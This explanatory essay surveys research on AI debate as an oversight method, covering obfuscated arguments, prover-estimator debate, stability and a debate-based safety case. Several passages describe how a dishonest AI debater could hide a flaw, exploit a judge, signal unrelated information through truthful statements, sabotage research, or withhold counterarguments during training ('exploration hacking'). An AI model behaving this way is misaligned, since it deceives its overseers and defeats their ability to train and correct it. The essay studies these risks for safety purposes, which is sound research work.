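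Suppose Alice hides one false leaf by repeatedly splitting a claim in two, and Bob can only check leaves one at a time. Twenty levels produce about a million leaves, but Alice has to write out only the branch under debate. If both debaters get a thousand times more computing power, Bob can search about ten more levels (2^10 = 1,024), while Alice can add many more than ten, so equal improvements favour Alice.

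The best objection is that stronger models gain judgement as well as speed. If Bob can tell with 90% accuracy which half of an argument contains the flaw, he will find it in 12% of arguments with 20 levels (0.9^20). At 99% accuracy he will find it in 82%. A modest gain in judgement can therefore make up for an enormous increase in the argument's size. Better judgement would not help with factoring, which has no known efficient method for telling which half contains the flaw. Nobody knows how many questions in science or law resemble factoring.

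The idea that obfuscation is what remains once surface tricks stop working comes from the physics debates, where it became prominent after stricter rules had curbed evasion. But other tactics may remain too. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can win with accurate statements and still choose among them to convey something unrelated to the question. In the paper's model, each statement may reveal very little, but the total revealed can grow with the number of rounds. This need not produce a wrong verdict, but it illustrates how hard it is to list every tactic in advance. Debaters can also still argue honestly, and defending the right answer may be the easiest way to win if surface tricks stop working, as it seems to have been in contest mathematics.

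### Why it might not

One reason for hope is that critics will improve along with proposers. Brown-Cohen and Irving assume that both debaters have the same heuristics and similar computing power, as two copies of one model would. Irving told a reader of their post that Alice should be unable to hide things from a similar model that can see her reasoning or context. This no longer holds if Alice is much stronger or very different. Even perfect equality between the debaters protects only against flaws that one of them could find, not against obfuscated arguments.

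Judges may also improve. Kenton and colleagues expect developers to use current AI systems to reward the next generation during training, because people cannot quickly judge work that runs to millions of tokens. There is some evidence that capable judges remain attentive. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 visibly checked the solution in 91% to 100% of their correct verdicts when a critic was present. The weaker gpt-oss-20B did this much less often, though on different tasks.

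A better judge will accept more good refutations, but if nobody has found the flaw, the judge can only help look for it. Kenton and colleagues also doubt that intelligence alone can keep a judge reliable. They hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, "no matter how intelligent", will find and exploit its flaws unless something in training prevents this. They think debate could prevent it, and their results support this for contest mathematics.

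Formal checking could remove some of the most fragile arguments, such as long proofs. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters might have to prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and debate only the less precise ones.

Many fragile arguments are not mathematical, however. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, an unelected official who drafted laws for New York State. A few phrases in them gave him enormous power, and the legislators who passed the laws did not notice. To show that such a law is harmless, a debater would have to defend every clause, and no proof checker can decide whether a phrase gives someone too much power. Kenton and colleagues likewise argue that nearly all tasks require some judgement.

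Finally, honest debaters may learn to choose robust arguments. Barnes says the honest side in the physics debates may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Whether this would be enough depends on what the debate's rules reward and on whether robust arguments exist for the questions that matter.

### Doubly-efficient debate

The original theory of debate allowed the honest side to simulate an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) introduces protocols in which the honest side can win using a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many.

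*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses the example of an AI that reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. In the basic protocol, Alice writes out the whole review, including her assessment of every study. Bob then points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater does little more work than the review itself requires, and the judge's work does not grow with the length of the review.

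A second version allows for variation in people's judgements. Alice might say there is a 70% chance that a human judge would find a clear flaw in a study. The debaters then each contribute a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers, drop any whole part, and record a flaw if the result is at most 0.7. If the numbers are 0.55 and 0.80, the sum is 1.35 and the result is 0.35, so they record a flaw. Neither debater can rig the outcome as long as the other's number is random.

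If Bob thinks the 70% is wrong, he can stop the debate, and the judge then collects repeated human judgements to check it. The proof shows that the number of judgements needed does not depend on the length of the review, but that number is still large. If shifting all human judgements by one percentage point changes the chance of the final answer by at most one point, the constants that Holland and colleagues give imply that the judge would need tens of millions of judgements (192 × 150² × log 100).

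*Debate is efficient with your time* studies how much of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose answering the question takes a computation with 2^20 (about a million) simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob names a faulty gate, which takes 20 bits. The judge reads those 20 bits, Alice's value for the gate and the values of its two inputs, 23 bits in all. Doubling the number of gates adds one bit. Letting the judge choose at random what to read would not help much.

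If debaters can find the flaw, a judge can confirm it with very little attention. The paper leaves open whether this still holds when the debaters' computing power is limited.

Splitting a task recursively would spare Alice from writing everything out, but it makes obfuscation possible again. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes one attempt to fix this. In the factoring example, Bob could multiply two primes of his own, so that he knows the factors, and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether a certain range contains one of them. If she doesn't know, there is less reason to believe her claims about RSA-2048. The method fails for some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, because Bob cannot create a similar puzzle whose solution he knows. A reader also objected that Alice could say she doesn't know. The reply was that this would count against her only if the two problems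 were equally hard, and nobody knew how to define equal hardness in a useful way.

### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate gives Bob an easier job. He no longer has to find the flaw, only to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator:

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
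3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. Together these imply a probability for each subclaim and a new one for the main claim.
4. If the new probability for the main claim differs from the old one in the direction Alice named, she gains. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the process repeats.
6. At the last level, the judge decides whether the chosen subclaim is true. Alice gains if Bob's probability for it was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if it was wrong in the other.

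Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also receives a small reward at the start if Bob agrees with her answer. Later rounds count for more.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with four subclaims, all of which must be true for her argument to hold. One is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0% and each subclaim 75%, because he thinks exactly one of the four is false. Alice picks a subclaim and says 75% is too low. Three times out of four the subclaim is true and she gains 0.25. Otherwise she loses 0.75. Her expected gain is zero (0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75), and it would also be zero if she said 75% was too high. In the older protocol, Bob would have had to guess which subclaim was false, and Alice would have won three times out of four.

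This works only if Bob knows as much as Alice. If she knew which subclaim was false, she could pick it, say that 75% was too high, and gain 0.75 while defending a false claim.

The main theorem is that, whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob can find probabilities that she cannot tell from the truth on average, and he needs only moderately more computing power than she does. Two practical difficulties remain. First, the proof uses the correct answers to construct Bob's strategy, so it shows that a suitable strategy exists but not that training will find it. Guan and Hou's small models did not learn to play the game well. Second, the bound on Bob's computing power contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

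### Why it rejects some true arguments

Bob can be dishonest too. Suppose Alice's claim is true and depends on ten subclaims all being true. Bob gives the claim a probability of 0% and each subclaim 90%, as if exactly one subclaim were false. His numbers are consistent, and his probability for each subclaim is only slightly wrong. Alice can show that one of the subclaims should have been given 100%, but this earns her only 0.10.

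Now suppose her claim rests on three studies and is true if at least two are sound. To give this claim no chance, Bob has to rule out more than one study being sound. He therefore has to give at least one study at most a one-in-three chance of being sound, and Alice gains at least 0.67 by picking it.

The table shows what Alice can earn from a true claim if Bob lies in this way, assuming a single split and a protocol under which errors can at most double. With the same settings, she would earn 0.25 if Bob were honest.

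| What the true claim requires | Probability Bob gives each subclaim | Alice's reward |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 of 3 subclaims | 33% | 0.67 |
| All 10 subclaims | 90% | 0.10 |
| All 100 subclaims | 99% | 0.01 |

Lying is worse for Bob than honesty in the first row, but better in the other two. As a fragile argument gets longer, Alice's reward for telling the truth approaches zero, which is also her expected reward for an obfuscated argument. The two can then no longer be distinguished by their rewards, so the protocol treats both as failures. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe this as a loss of usefulness rather than safety, because Alice still gains nothing by lying.

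Formally, stability limits how much errors can grow. Suppose each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of differing from its true value. The argument is ρ-stable if the main claim then has a probability of at most ρε of changing, however the errors are related. The value of ρ is 1.5 when two of three subclaims are enough, 4 for a majority claim that two thirds of the papers support, and 10 when all ten subclaims must be true.

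In a tree with several levels, errors can grow by a factor of ρ at each level. If a claim depends on a majority of 99 papers, and each paper's reliability depends on a similar majority, a tree with five levels has about 9.5 billion leaves (99^5). With a ρ of 4, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal is on the order of 4^5, or 1,024. If all the subclaims must be true, ρ equals the number of subclaims, and stability doesn't reduce the number of debates needed.

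### What the July 2026 revision corrected

The first version of the paper, from June 2025, contained an error in its main theorem. It defined stability using conditional probabilities, but the corrected definition uses marginal ones. A marginal probability is the chance that a subclaim is true when nothing is known about the others. Suppose two studies use the same data, so they are either both sound or both unsound, and there is a 90% chance that both are sound. Each study has a 90% marginal probability of being sound. But the conditional probability that the second is sound is 100% if the first is sound and 0% if it isn't.

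Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error and joined the original team as authors. The revised protocol still rewards true answers only if stability holds. The new definition is equivalent to fractional block sensitivity, a measure that complexity theorists already used.

The three of them and Brown-Cohen then used this connection to design the October 2026 protocol, in which Bob can object that an argument is too sensitive to error. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, using odds he calculates from the argument's structure, so he doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. Li and colleagues show that a single debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d, where d is the number of levels, so repeating the debate enough times will almost certainly catch it.

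The October protocol's guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate because it holds for every question rather than on average, and because honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, which makes it harder to learn. But the October protocol covers the same class of problems.

### Do important questions have stable arguments?

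Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that a stable argument exists whenever there are enough independent pieces of evidence for a claim. Their construction uses majority votes, an idea they trace to John von Neumann. If three independent pieces of evidence are each 90% reliable, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If all three come from the same source and share its errors, that falls to 90%. The judge therefore needs some reason to believe the evidence is independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge that people may be unable to tell whether it is.

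An honest debater needs only one stable argument, and training should favour stable arguments over fragile ones. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* applies this to code review. Reviewers often cannot find a bug directly, but they can see where bugs are likely and ask for tests. If Alice, the prover, supplies enough tests, no single test has to be decisive. If she has written code whose bugs neither side can find, Bob, the estimator, can give her claims low probabilities.

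Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A judge could already avoid being fooled by ignoring every suspicious argument, but this would also mean rejecting honest arguments that look the same. The difficulty was to avoid both errors, and according to Barnes the protocol does not solve the examples in the original post.

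One of Barnes's counterexamples, from Christiano, is unsupervised translation. A model that has learned a language only from texts in that language may know what a sentence means without having any short, stable argument that people could check. Barnes adds that such cases may be rare. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that even here a lie might be hard to sustain, because a false translation would soon contradict itself.

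Stability alone is also not enough. Barnes points out that it has to be weighed against compactness, since an argument with a lot of redundant evidence may be too long to explore. Irving adds that Alice must know the answers to her own subclaims. Otherwise, a mathematical trick could make almost any argument stable by replacing its subclaims with others that nobody can answer.

Jacob Pfau, another researcher at UK AISI, proposed a test in the same discussion. The debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem, and the judge, who can't see it, decides whether the proof uses another specific theorem. The dishonest side may present a different proof that is also correct. The honest side then has to argue about which proof is more natural, much as a researcher might when recommending an experiment. Pfau found it unclear what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

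Stable arguments seem most likely for questions that many separate observations bear on, such as whether a drug works, and least likely for claims that something contains no serious flaw, because one exception would make such a claim false. A hundred passed tests are good evidence that a program usually works, but not that it has no hidden function triggered only by a rare input. Barnes's doubts matter most here, since supervisors of AI systems often need to rule out such exceptions.

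### What a safety case would need

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* describes a situation in which much could depend on this. A slightly superhuman AI system does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. One copy of the system answers questions but cannot run code. Another carries out projects that would take a person one or two weeks, working for about 12 hours at a time in an offline data centre that the company then resets.

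The company would use debate to train the system to be honest. It would have to show that the system had learned to play the debate game nearly as well as possible, that a system playing this well makes few mistakes, that the system would not become much less honest in use, and that the company could tolerate the remaining errors. Obfuscation could undermine the second claim, because training gives a system less incentive to be honest if it can win or force a draw with wrong answers. Frequent obfuscation would matter, but occasional obfuscation might not, since some errors are tolerable in this setting.

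The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate to prevent this. The system would give no answer to questions without a stable argument. That is safe, but the system would have little use if most research questions were like this. The sketch concludes that nobody can yet make a strong argument of this kind for a real system.

### Why present trends settle little

Recent training experiments have not shown clear obfuscation, but this doesn't settle whether stronger models will obfuscate more. Stronger models may tend to solve the problem instead, or the tasks may just have been too small to hide anything in.

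Judge hacking may also hide a tendency to obfuscate. A debater that can win with capital letters and confident demands doesn't need to learn the harder skill of building an argument tree with a well-hidden flaw. Obfuscation may therefore appear later, if judges improve. But if Kenton and colleagues are right that strong optimisation can exploit any fixed judge, dishonest debaters may always have easier tricks, and obfuscation could stay rare even while debate is failing.

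Debaters might also avoid strategies that would have won, which the safety case calls exploration hacking. A model might withhold good counterarguments to keep people from learning of them, so that training cannot reinforce them. Its behaviour in training would then be a poor guide to what it could do later. The safety case requires evidence that the model has not passed up large rewards in this way, but nobody yet knows how to get it reliably.

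Irving and Barnes agree that better experiments are needed. Irving thinks the studies since 2020 have lacked the statistical power to detect obfuscation. Barnes would rather see well-trained, better-informed judges engage deeply with each debate and reach the right answer almost every time. Experiments that aim only for a statistically significant improvement over a baseline need so many debates that each one has to be cheap and shallow.
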